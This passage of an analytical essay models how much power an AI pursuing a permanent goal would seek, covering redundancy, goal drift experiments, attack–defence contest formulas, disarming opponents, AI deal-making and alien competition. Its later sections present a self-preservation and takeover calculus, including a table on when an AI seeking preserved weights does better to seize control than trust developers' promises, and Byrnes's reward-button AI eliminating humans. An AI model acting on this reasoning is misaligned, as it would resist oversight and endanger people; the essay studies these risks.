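Passive states persist without help. A crystal in stable rock can last for billions of years, and a clay tablet in dry ground can last for thousands. Active states, such as a lit lamp, a running computer or a living population, end soon after their energy supply stops. The car is mostly passive, especially in a cold, dark, dry vault, but the robots and alarms that guard it are active.

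An active state with an energy store E and a yearly upkeep u lasts E/u years if nothing else goes wrong. A kilogram of uranium-235 would run a guard robot that draws one kilowatt for about 2,500 years, if every atom split and no energy went to waste, and each further kilogram would add another 2,500 years. An agent that wants the car guarded for as long as possible can therefore always use more fuel, even if it is alone in the universe.

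But fuel is useful only if the car survives long enough to need it. With a hazard of 0.01% a year, 20 kilograms of fuel (enough for 50,000 years of power) would give 99.3% of the guarded years the guardian could expect with an unlimited supply. A guardian that deals better with other threats has a use for more fuel.

Fuel can also be lost in storage. Half of any stock of uranium-235 decays every 704 million years. If a store loses a fraction λ of its contents each year, it lasts (1/λ) × ln(1 + λE/u) years, and doubling the store adds at most one half-life. Running the robot for a billion years would take about 680 tonnes of uranium, compared with 400 if uranium didn't decay. Running it for ten billion years would take about 7.7 million tonnes, compared with 4,000. Over such long periods, a guardian would do better with a fuel that doesn't decay, such as hydrogen, if it could build a fusion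 reactor.

No finite store can supply a constant upkeep forever, so an agent with the "always" function needs either a passive state or an upkeep that keeps falling. If the robot's power use fell by 1% every year, its total use over all future time would equal 100 years of use at the starting rate, and one kilogram of uranium would more than supply it. But it is hard to see how the robot could keep working as its power use fell toward zero, so a sealed vault that needs no robot looks more promising.

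### Copies, repair and shared causes

Even passive things age, and the usual remedy is to keep several copies and replace the ones that fail. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) include this remedy in their argument that AI could keep an institution and its goals in place for millions or even trillions of years. In a forum discussion of the paper, Trammell asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) free of errors for a billion years.

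Finnveden's answer starts from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, in which a given bit has a chance of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping each day. At that rate, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. If each bit is stored three times and all three copies are reset once a day to the majority value, an error becomes permanent only when at least two copies flip on the same day. The chance of a lasting error in any particular bit over the billion years is then about one in four billion, but a petabyte has so many bits that around two million would still be wrong. With five copies, at least three have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

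Earthquakes and careless deletions can destroy all the copies at one site, so Finnveden adds more sites. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and the guardian restores lost data within a day, the chance of losing everything on a given day is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. The data then have a 99.96% chance of lasting a billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage for one petabyte of data.

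Speed of repair matters as much as the number of copies. If restoring a site took ten days instead of one, the chance of losing all five sites at once would rise about 10,000-fold, and the data would have about a 3% chance of lasting a billion years.

Trammell pointed out that any fixed number of copies will fail eventually, but the number needed grows very slowly, as in Sandberg and Armstrong's calculation. Seven copies of each bit at six sites, or 42 petabytes, would be enough for a trillion years at the same level of safety. The original 25 petabytes would fit on about 800 large hard drives, which might draw eight kilowatts in all. Going from a billion years to a trillion would require less than twice as much storage but about 1,700 times as much energy. Finnveden's calculation leaves out energy because he assumes a working civilisation that supplies the electricity and replaces worn-out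 hardware.

He also assumes that the sites fail independently. Suppose that once every ten million years, on average, a disaster destroys every site on the planet. The chance of getting through a billion years is then e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero, and adding sites on the same planet can't raise it. A fifth site would help the guardian little, because with four, independent failures are already far less likely to destroy every site than a shared disaster is. The guardian needs to place copies farther apart. A copy on another planet would survive an asteroid that strikes the Earth, and a copy near another star would survive the death of the Sun.

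Protection against accidents can therefore be a reason to go into space, but perhaps not very far. Finnveden and colleagues think that a civilisation whose only aim was to outlive the Earth could stay in a few neighbouring solar systems. It would have plenty of time to reach them. Complex life on Earth has perhaps one or two billion years left, and the Sun will probably swallow the planet in seven or eight billion.

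Until then, the main natural dangers are asteroids, comets and huge volcanic eruptions. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters carry a risk of about one in 10,000 this century of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting another million years. But they argue that a civilisation of AIs would be much safer. An impact or eruption threatens people worldwide mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared, and diseases would not affect them.

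### How an institution might keep its goal

Intact data keep a car red only if somebody acts on them. For that role, Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but not superintelligence. They also assume that people could learn to give such systems the goals they intend, given enough time and effort, and that the resulting institution would start out with no military or economic rival. They claim that such an institution is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to build it.

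The institution would store its goal as one or more whole minds, either AI systems or emulated human brains. Unlike a written rule, a stored mind could judge how the goal applies to a case nobody had imagined when the goal was set. Whenever a hard question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, tell it the facts, and ask what to do. The copy would have had no experiences since the day of storage, and so no earlier chance to drift from the original goal.

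Other AI systems would do the daily work, and their goal would be to do whatever the fresh copies recommended. The institution could often reset most of them to a state it had already tested. For jobs that need long experience, it could have less experienced systems watch for dangerous behaviour. To manage errors in computation, the institution can run each part of a calculation on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needed for each part grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length.

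Learning the facts of a case might change a fresh copy's values. The institution could brief several copies separately, with the evidence in different orders, and compare their judgments. If the copies kept disagreeing about a subject, the institution could choose a safe but imperfect option and avoid the subject afterwards. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy, or even all technological progress. That would remove most opportunities for values to drift, but an institution that stopped technological progress too early might never be able to leave the Earth.

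Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid", but they are less sure that AI systems would keep the right motives, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since that would be compatible with complete stagnation. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they suggest giving that at least a 20% probability. They expect the remaining threats to be aliens, the eventual end of usable resources, and a physical event that affects the whole universe.

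Later writing has mostly built on this argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls it the best extended discussion of lock-in, and observes that constitutions and scriptures already last for centuries partly because people can copy the texts unchanged. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) applies the design to a world government that wants to enforce a constitution forever. The government could consult the original AI about any dispute, much as if the US Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

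The same essay adds the idea of "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who can secure power for only ten years might use those years to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. If each stage carries a 1% risk of failure, reaching a billion years takes 27 stages and succeeds 76% of the time, and reaching a trillion takes 37 stages and succeeds 69% of the time. The hazard shrinks roughly like 1/t, so the chance of lasting forever is still zero. But a guardian that begins with modest defences can last a very long time if each stage really does secure twice as many years as the one before. The essay gives more reasons to expect rulers to try this than to think that the risk per stage would stay so low.

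If Finnveden and colleagues are right, protection against decay, accidents and drift takes fairly few resources. A guardian would want a good vault, many hard drives, a staff of AI systems and outposts around a few other stars. This is a lot for protecting one red car, but a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources. If the guardian's needs keep growing without limit, the cause must then be opponents or the fuel needed for upkeep over immense periods.

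Trammell asked whether a civilisation that devoted 96% of its storage to spare copies might lose out to less careful competitors, and whether even one without competitors might accept some drift in exchange for more capacity. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the decision-makers, need so much protection. Wei Dai, another commenter, thought the important question was how much value lock-in would be expected to sacrifice, because a method that works but gives up 99% of what the future could be worth is feasible only in a technical sense.

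### Drift in the guardian's own goals

A capable agent would usually want to prevent drift in its goals. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered the agent to enjoy burning books, its future self would destroy what it now wants to protect, so it has a strong reason to guard its utility function.

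*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent makes only safe modifications to itself if it foresees how they would affect its later actions and judges the results by its present utility function. An agent that doesn't foresee those effects is indifferent to the modifications. The theorem assumes that the agent already plans optimally, so it shows why an agent would want to keep its goal but not that a real agent would succeed.

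A guardian may have to approve a successor that is more intelligent than itself and whose actions it can't predict exactly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the problem of trusting such a successor to pursue your goals, which is known as Vingean reflection. In the formal models, agents that trust their successors because they trust their own reasoning run into contradictions, while agents that trust them for no reason can put off a task forever, because each expects a later one to do it.

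Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals is hard. If an AI system's goals are contained in one small, clearly written component, the guardian can copy and protect it. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and impulses, and a society of AIs might have no single utility function. Software is also easier to alter than brains, so without a determined effort to prevent it, AI might speed up goal drift instead of ending it.

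Tomasik also quotes Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement. An AI that can't prove its changes correct runs a separate risk with each one, so after a billion changes it is practically certain to have gone wrong. To have a 90% chance of making a billion changes safely, it would have to keep the risk of each change to about one in ten billion. Tomasik doubts that proofs could achieve this for AI systems as opaque as today's.

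But the guardian partly controls how many changes it goes through. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to make to itself, and claims to prove that in some circumstances no gate can meet two conditions at once. The first is that the chances of accepting an unsafe change have a finite sum, which is again the condition for lasting forever. The second is that the chances of accepting a good change have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops. A guardian looking after a car could give up the second condition and refuse every further change once its methods are good enough, unless rivals force it to keep improving.

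Evidence from current AI systems is mixed and covers very short periods. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, found that all the AI agents it evaluated tended to drift more from their assigned goals in long, changing tasks with pressure to do something else. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), by Menon, Saebo and colleagues, repeated one of these tests, a stock-trading simulation, with newer models. Each agent had to maximise a fund's profits for 30 steps while news and messages pushed it to cut emissions instead. Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, showed more than minor fluctuations.

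The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let them continue it. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted drift on their own, continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the experiments. This supports consulting fresh copies, since a successor that learns its job from its predecessor's records may also pick up the mistakes in them. Each model's clean record comes from only ten runs of 30 steps, too few to show that the chance of a lapse is much below 1% per step.

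Two other experiments let models revise their own instructions or values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, and three values appeared across all the models from the first version onwards. But the paper warns that stable statements of values don't guarantee stable behaviour. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents could edit the values they had received. A preliminary reading found that the statements grew longer and more specific to the task. The spread in scores between agents with different starting values was also a third as wide as when the values stayed fixed. This suggests an agent free to revise its values may fit them to its current task, which a guardian of a permanent state can't allow.

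Drift also limits how many guards are worth having. Suppose each guard has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of turning against the goal, and any single guard could repaint the car. A thousand guards would then create a risk of one in a million per year, so beyond some point another guard adds more danger than it removes. But if three of five guards must agree to open the vault, and the guardian tests and resets all five every year, the yearly risk falls to about one in 10²⁶, provided the guards go wrong independently.

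### Failures that copies share

Independence is the assumption most open to doubt. Wei Dai's main objection in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In* is about a civilisation that wants to fill the world with pleasure as efficiently as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument for a design that seems twice as efficient but actually produces something other than pleasure. The civilisation's AIs are copies that all share a flaw in their reasoning, so the argument convinces them and they all vote for the design. Adding a thousand more copies would not change the result.

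Finnveden broadly agreed that a civilisation that keeps thinking about its values can't be sure of avoiding this. It could have many different people and AIs check each argument, or it could be "unreasonably conservative" and forbid anything resembling philosophy, which he thought was a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter to catch every misleading argument, and added that new technology often raises philosophical questions anyway. The red car is a simpler goal than pleasure, but the guardian would still have to decide whether a car with every part replaced is the same car, or whether it is still red in the dark.

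Nobody can estimate the risk from a flaw like this, or from unknown physical dangers, by counting past failures. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years, while their own longest forecasts cover a trillion. No experiment could detect a risk of one in a billion per year from all such causes combined, yet that risk would leave only a 37% chance of surviving a billion years and practically no chance of surviving a trillion.

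If nothing can reduce that risk, the total risk can't fall below it, but the guardian couldn't be sure that nothing would help. It would have reasons to do research, to build copies on different principles so that they don't share a flaw, and to keep spare matter and energy for emergencies. None of these efforts has an obvious stopping point, although doing more might bring very little benefit. Some of the research could also produce the argument that misleads the guardian.

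## Opponents who respond to the defences

Unlike rust, a vandal can respond to the guardian's defences. If he finds the garage locked, he can come back with bolt cutters, bribe a guard or wait for a power cut. Defences that worked last year may fail this year because somebody has studied them. A hundred guards are far more than the guardian needs to stop a teenager but far too few to stop an army. Whether the guardian has enough resources to prevent deliberate interference therefore depends on how strong its defences are compared with the attack.

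### The contest between attack and defence

Economists describe such struggles with a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources of each side into its chance of winning. The best-known one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Let D be the guardian's defence resources, A the attacker's resources, and w the number of units of attack that one unit of defence offsets. The chance that an attack succeeds is then

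A / (A + wD).

A unit of defence is as effective as a unit of attack when w is 1, more effective when w is 10, and less effective when w is 0.1. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, give a version of the formula in which one side has an advantage, and they note that this side is usually, but not always, the defender. Against an attacker with 100 units, the guardian needs the following amounts.

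| Chance that an attack succeeds | Defence cheaper (w = 10) | Equal (w = 1) | Defence dearer (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 1% | 990 | 9,900 | 99,000 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 99,900 | 999,000 |

If each unit of defence is ten times as effective, the guardian needs a tenth of the resources in every case, but each tenfold cut in the risk still takes about ten times as much. The resources needed also rise in proportion to the attacker's strength. If both sides double their resources, the chance of success stays the same, as *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) states. If only the attacker grows, from 100 units to 1,000, the risk to a guardian with 9,900 units and w = 1 rises from 1% to 9.2%.

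When w is 1, the chance that an attack succeeds is the attacker's share of all the resources in the contest. If there is one attack a year, a guardian that wants a 90% chance of keeping the car red for a century has to hold the yearly risk to about 0.105%, which takes about 950 times the attacker's resources. For a million years, it needs about 9.5 million times the attacker's resources. This is the reciprocal case again, with the guardian's resources measured in units of the attacker's strength.

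The result depends heavily on how decisive an advantage in resources is. Economists often model this by raising A and D to a power m before comparing them. If both sides' resources are equally effective, holding each attack's chance of success to 1% takes 99 times the attacker's resources when m is 1, but only about 10 times when m is 2, and 9,801 times when m is a half. As m grows without limit, the side with more resources becomes certain to win, and the guardian needs only to stay slightly ahead.

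Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the chance that an attack succeeds depends on the difference between the guardian's resources (D) and the attacker's (A) instead of their ratio. That chance is 1/(1 + e^(k(D − A))), where k sets how much each unit of advantage counts. With k = 0.04, the value in Hirshleifer's examples, the guardian needs a lead of about 115 units to reduce the risk to 1%, which means 215 units against an attacker with 100 and 1,115 against one with 1,000. As in the halving case, each further halving of a small risk takes a fixed addition, here only about 17 units.

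Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, and the difference form to fit conflicts with refuges, poor information and winners who get tired or distracted. A guardian protecting one known object in one known place seems closer to the ratio form, which is more demanding, so hiding the car might protect it better than guarding it.

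### What the attacker stands to gain

These formulas treat the attacker's resources as fixed, but attackers decide how much to commit. Suppose that turning the car blue is worth $1,000 to a vandal, who can see the defences before deciding how much to spend. If he spends A dollars, his expected gain is 1,000 × A/(A + wD) − A. Once wD reaches $1,000, this is negative for every A above zero, so he does best to spend nothing. If a dollar of defence is as effective as a dollar of attack, $1,000 of defences is enough to deter him, however rich he is. The same defences would deter a thousand such vandals, provided they act separately.

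So a finite defence can be enough to deter opponents who weigh costs against gains. The amount needed depends on how much they want to interfere, not on how much they own. Deterrence works because the defences are already in place when the opponent decides whether to interfere. Hirshleifer shows that if both sides choose simultaneously, the ratio form never allows peace. If neither side commits anything, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the smallest effort by one would raise its chance to 100%.

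The difference form does allow peace, and also allows one side to give up. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one party values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units and the second commits nothing, yet the second still wins 6.7% of the time. A 93.3% chance of winning might satisfy a firm competing for a contract, but a guardian that faced the same contest every year would have only an even chance of keeping the car red for ten years.

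Attackers who want to take something over often have reasons to limit the damage they do. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invader whose assault damages the territory it hopes to win, so a harder fight leaves it with a smaller prize. An attacker who only wants to end the state of affairs being defended doesn't mind what else the attack destroys.

Deterrence fails against an opponent with no better use for its resources. A second AI whose only goal is that the same car be blue forever would commit everything it had, however poor its chances, because it would lose nothing it cared about. To be safe from it, the guardian would have to outmatch its entire stock of resources, and the rival would have the same reason to outmatch the guardian. A human vandal has other uses for their resources, such as paying rent. Rival AIs with opposed lasting-state goals would therefore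 create a far larger need for resources than even a large number of vandals would.

### How the balance changes with scale

Scholars of war call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence–defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio can change as both sides invest more. The Tullock formula, by contrast, represents the ratio with a number, w, that is fixed for a given technology.

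Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a border with several points where an invader might cross. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. Suppose there are ten crossing points, each side can use at most one unit of force at each point, and only the attacker's strength beyond twice the defender's at a point gets through. If each side has one unit, the attacker gets 0.8 units through. With three units each, it gets 1.2 through, with four it gets 0.8 through, and with five it gets nothing through. Growth in both armies helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

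Once the defender has half a unit at every crossing point, an attacker with five million units does no better than one with five, because only one unit fits at each point. An absolute amount of defence is then enough for the guardian. The Tullock formula has no such ceiling because it doesn't limit how much force can act in one place.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of software flaws. A program has a fixed number of flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found and fixed it. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker has nine useful ones on average. That average rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100.

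The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold:

- The defender can make any single point of attack safe by covering it fully.
- With enough resources it can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment it leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

A sealed vault with one door might meet these conditions with modest resources, since it has far fewer points to cover than a national border.

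Missiles are a likely exception. In a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the military literature, a defender divides D interceptors evenly among A incoming missiles, and each interceptor destroys its target with probability P. If every missile that gets past hits its target, the average number of hits is A × (1 − P)^(D/A). With P at 90% and equal numbers on both sides, ten missiles produce one hit on average and 100 produce ten. To average one hit in 100 attacks, the defender needs 400 interceptors against 100 missiles and 5,000 against 1,000. The attacker would stop gaining from scale only if the defender could fill the sky so densely that nothing got past, but interceptors that close together would interfere with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of drones might achieve that density, since drones can hover, coordinate and each take on several attackers in turn.

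Two simplifications limit what a guardian could conclude from these models. Each model covers a single round of conflict, although Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to survive further rounds. The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear while the two sides search. Over millions of years, opponents would invent points of attack that nobody had listed, such as a new way to cut through the vault or mislead the AI that guards it. Even if a guardian stops changing its own software, opponents it doesn't control can keep inventing new attacks.

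Nobody knows whether advances in AI will favour attackers or defenders overall. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools for finding flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later, but also that such tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the same tools serve both sides, and it mentions one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biology. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a cyber arms race in which the attacker's AI both strengthens its attacks and makes the defender's AI less effective. This second effect is zero when the defender has invested nothing and grows with the defender's investment, so a guardian with extensive defences would also give its opponents more to erode.

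### How much power is enough?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the oldest well-known argument that an agent can't be secure with what it has. He wrote that even people who would be content with moderate power keep seeking more, because they cannot protect what they have "without the acquisition of more". His reason was that some people enjoy conquest, and anyone who only defends will eventually lose to them. Hobbes also thought that people pose roughly equal threats to each other, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by scheming in secret or joining with others.

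The political scientist John Mearsheimer applied a similar argument to states in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). No authority protects states from one another, and no state can be sure of the others' intentions. A state also can't tell how large a lead would keep it safe today, let alone in twenty years. Mearsheimer concluded that great powers seek as much power as they can get, and that the safest position is to have no equal. The designer of a guardian faces the same uncertainty over a much longer period.

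Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) Mearsheimer was partly answering, thought that states mainly want to keep their position. A state that grows too strong frightens others into arming and forming alliances against it. In the Tullock formula, a guardian that doubles its resources lowers its risk only if its opponents' resources less than double. Suppose the guardian has 900 units, its opponents have 100, and w is 1, so the risk is 10%. If it grows to 1,800 units and its neighbours respond by raising the opposing total to 250, the risk rises to 12.2%.

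Charles Glaser added in the 1990s that a state can sometimes protect itself best through restraint. If it can choose weapons that are clearly for defence, it can reassure a rival without making itself vulnerable. According to *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021), defensive realists such as Waltz and Glaser think a state might infer others' intentions from how they arm, while offensive realists such as Mearsheimer consider this hopeless because an aggressor has reason to hide its aims.

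Part of the dispute depends on how effective defence is. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When defence has a large advantage, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. States need the most weapons when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is still possible but difficult. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be quick and less damaging.

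Waltz's argument applies to an AI guardian only while others are strong enough to resist it. Humans could form an alliance against an AI that openly fortified a continent, but they might not be able to if it had already overtaken them in secret. Mearsheimer thought that a state which dominated its own region would try to preserve its position, and that oceans made it practically impossible to conquer the whole world. Even on this more pessimistic view, an agent needs only enough power to be stronger than every rival within reach. This doesn't explain why an agent with no rivals should keep expanding.

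### Taking away the opponent's ability to interfere

A guardian can also reduce the opposition, A, instead of increasing its defences, D. In the Tullock formula, cutting the opposition from 100 units to one has the same effect as multiplying the defences by 100. If nobody is left who could repaint the car, the guardian needs no army. An agent that needs few resources may therefore still be a danger to others. Even if it wanted only one garage, it might have a reason to disarm everybody who could break into it.

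*Reward Button Alignment* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes a hypothetical AI with this kind of reason. The AI keeps learning from reward, and its reward function is connected to a physical button on a wall. After a few presses, it comes to want more of them, much as a person comes to want an addictive drug. The developers can then offer to press the button if the AI writes a working app or earns a million dollars. The AI has a reason to do the work as long as it can't get control of the button or manipulate the people who press it.

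Byrnes calls this "a terrible plan", because a sufficiently capable AI would do better to seize the button. He is unsure what it would do next, but it might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons. He thinks it would probably want to wipe out most or all humans if it could, since people with power might switch off or destroy the buttons. It might instead remove that risk by turning humans into a tamer species of enthusiastic button pressers.

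Each press is a separate, brief event, but for future presses to be possible, the AI has to protect a working button connected to its own reward. Wanting repeated events can therefore create a need to keep something in place, even if the AI has no "always" goal. Some readers of the post doubted that a more intelligent successor would still want the button, and suggested that it might come to want something only loosely related. Byrnes replied that a system that keeps learning would find that nothing else satisfied it.

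Standing defences usually leave some risk every year, while an attempt to remove an opponent concentrates much of the risk in one event. Suppose the guardian's defences leave a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. It could instead try to disarm its opponents, with an 80% chance of ending the danger for good and a 20% chance of losing the car. Standing defences have a 90% chance of protecting the car for a century, which is better than the attempt, but only a 37% chance over 1,000 years, which is far worse. The two options are equal at about 223 years. Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss a similar effect between human rivals. Fighting can change the balance of power far into the future in ways that a series of short settlements can't, so parties who care more about the future may be more willing to fight.

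If the standing defences leave a constant hazard, an agent with the "always" function would accept almost any gamble that could end the danger permanently, which is a troubling property of lasting-state goals. But permanence is a demanding assumption. If the agent removed today's opponents but left people free to build another AI, the danger would come back. The agent would have to watch everyone who might become an opponent, for as long as the goal lasts. Some yearly risk would then return, and the attempt would be worthwhile only if that risk were sufficiently lower than before.

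### Agreements, and promises without an end

An agreement could be safer for both sides. The owner's neighbours would lose very little by promising never to paint her car blue, and a guardian that trusted them would not need to disarm them. But agreements rarely make defences unnecessary. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that parties who settle still arm themselves, because weapons improve their bargaining position and nobody can enforce the settlement.

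Redwood Research's 2026 proposal to satisfy AI preferences that are easy to meet is an attempt at such an agreement. Developers would first look for a benefit that the AI values almost as much as anything else they could easily give it. To test a benefit, they would offer the AI a choice between receiving it for certain and taking a 99% chance of the easily provided outcome it wants most, with a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. If the AI is indifferent, the benefit is about right. The developers would then provide the benefit on every task unless they caught the AI undermining their control.

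If the AI tries to seize control, it gets the outcome it wants most if it succeeds and the neutral outcome if it fails. If it cooperates, it gets 99% of the value of its preferred outcome, provided that the developers keep their word. It should therefore cooperate as long as its chance of seizing control is below 0.99 times its confidence that they will. If it is 95% confident, rebellion becomes attractive only when its chance of success exceeds about 94%. If it is 50% confident, that threshold falls to about 50%, even though the offer is the same.

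The AI may have good reasons to doubt an offer, since developers have a great deal of control over what it believes and it may suspect that the offer is part of a test. Redwood Research therefore recommends that developers keep their promises even in experiments. Its post reports two trials that offered Claude Opus 4.6 charitable donations and other small benefits. The model generally denied having such hidden preferences, and the post does not settle how much those denials show.

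The condition also assumes that every unintended preference is easy to satisfy. According to Redwood Research, if 90% of an AI's unintended motivation were easy to satisfy and 10% were ambitious, the ambitious part would drive the AI's behaviour once the rest was satisfied, although the AI would still have something to lose if caught. That ambitious part could be a goal about a lasting world state. Redwood Research also says the approach can't be scaled up indefinitely, because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity would very likely succeed if it tried to take control.

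Developers can't test a wish for permanently stored weights this way, because they can't make the offer repeatedly. Redwood Research suggests that developers would have to rely on what the AI says about itself or on its answers to hypothetical questions. These are weaker evidence than a choice with real consequences.

Developers can still make the promise. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models. Storage takes few resources, so this is one of the easiest lasting wishes to grant. But the promise doesn't extend beyond the company's existence, so decades of storage have some value under the "count" function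 but none under "always" unless someone else takes over afterwards.

A promise with no end date is hard to trust even when nobody intends to break it. Companies fail, governments change and later generations may not feel bound. If an AI is 99% confident that the promise will hold in any given year, it can give the promise only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. Seized control might not last either, so the AI has to compare the two. Suppose the AI would have a 0.1% chance of losing control each year after seizing it. The last column below gives the chance of success above which trying to seize control does better than relying on the promise.

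| Years the state must last | Promise holds | Control lasts, once gained | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 0.01% |

An AI that wants its weights kept for ten years should accept the promise unless it is very likely to succeed in seizing control. If it wants them kept for a thousand years, it should be willing to try even with a one-in-8,000 chance of success. The answers differ because the promise is more likely than seized control to fail in any given year. If both had a 1% yearly risk of failing, the promise would be better over every period. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, argues that AI institutions could be durable. If it is right, agreements are harder to sustain, because control looks more durable than a promise.

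The comparison leaves out the option of waiting. An AI can accept the promise now and try to seize control later if it learns that the developers are about to break their word and it can still act. This option makes agreement more attractive today, but it also means that the agreement may last only until the balance of power shifts.

The yearly figure may also be the wrong way to describe the AI's doubt. If the AI is 99% sure that the developers are the sort of people whose promise will hold for a century, its confidence for the whole century is 99%. Institutions can also improve the odds by keeping copies of the weights. If three organisations each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing their copy, and the others replace any lost copy at the end of each year, the weights have a 99.99% chance of lasting a century. This would fail if a single law ordered every copy destroyed.

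### Opponents nobody has met

If a guardian has dealt with every threat on Earth, the argument for taking distant resources depends largely on opponents that may exist elsewhere. These are the distant aliens in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another page of the supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, describes an AI encountering aliens after hundreds of millions of years and refers to a 2021 paper by the economist Robin Hanson and co-authors.

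Hanson and his co-authors note that humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe. They suggest this is because some civilisations expand quickly and prevent new ones from arising in the regions they occupy, so a species like ours can only appear before the expansion arrives. When they fit this model to the available evidence, they estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe. Each would eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. Nobody has observed such a civilisation, and the estimates depend on the idea that our early arrival needs this kind of explanation.

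Until aliens appear, a guardian has to protect the car from everything else. If the combined risk from all other dangers is one in a billion per year, the car has an 82% chance of lasting 200 million years and a 14% chance of lasting two billion. If the risk is one in a million per year, the car has practically no chance of lasting even 200 million years, and the guardian gains almost nothing by preparing for aliens. But a guardian that wants to prepare can't wait until aliens appear, because by then they may hold the galaxies it needs.

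In a contest decided by the ratio of resources, a guardian with ten solar systems would have no real chance against a civilisation with 100,000 galaxies. The guardian would therefore have a strong reason to expand as fast as possible, since every galaxy it took would also be one its opponents could not use. Even expanding this fast would not make the car safe. If the two sides had equal resources and defence had no advantage, each attack would have a 50% chance of success. To keep that chance at 0.1% against an equal opponent, a unit of defence would have to offset about 1,000 units of attack.

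So it matters whether defenders have the advantage in conflicts between star systems. The philosopher William MacAskill considered this possibility in his 2025 work on how the future might become locked in. If defence is strongly favoured, whoever settles a star system first could hold it indefinitely. Distance helps the defender, because an attacker can fight only with what it carries or sends across light years of space. An attacker looking for resources could also find undefended stars elsewhere.

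But holding a star system is easier than protecting one car inside it. A one-tonne object travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about three billion tonnes of TNT. An invader who wanted the planet intact would have little use for such a weapon, but an opponent who only wanted to destroy the car might need just one to get through, as in the missile model. However, it is hard to see why aliens would care about the colour of a car. They would more probably destroy it by accident while using the Sun for something else, and it might take little to persuade them to leave one small region alone.

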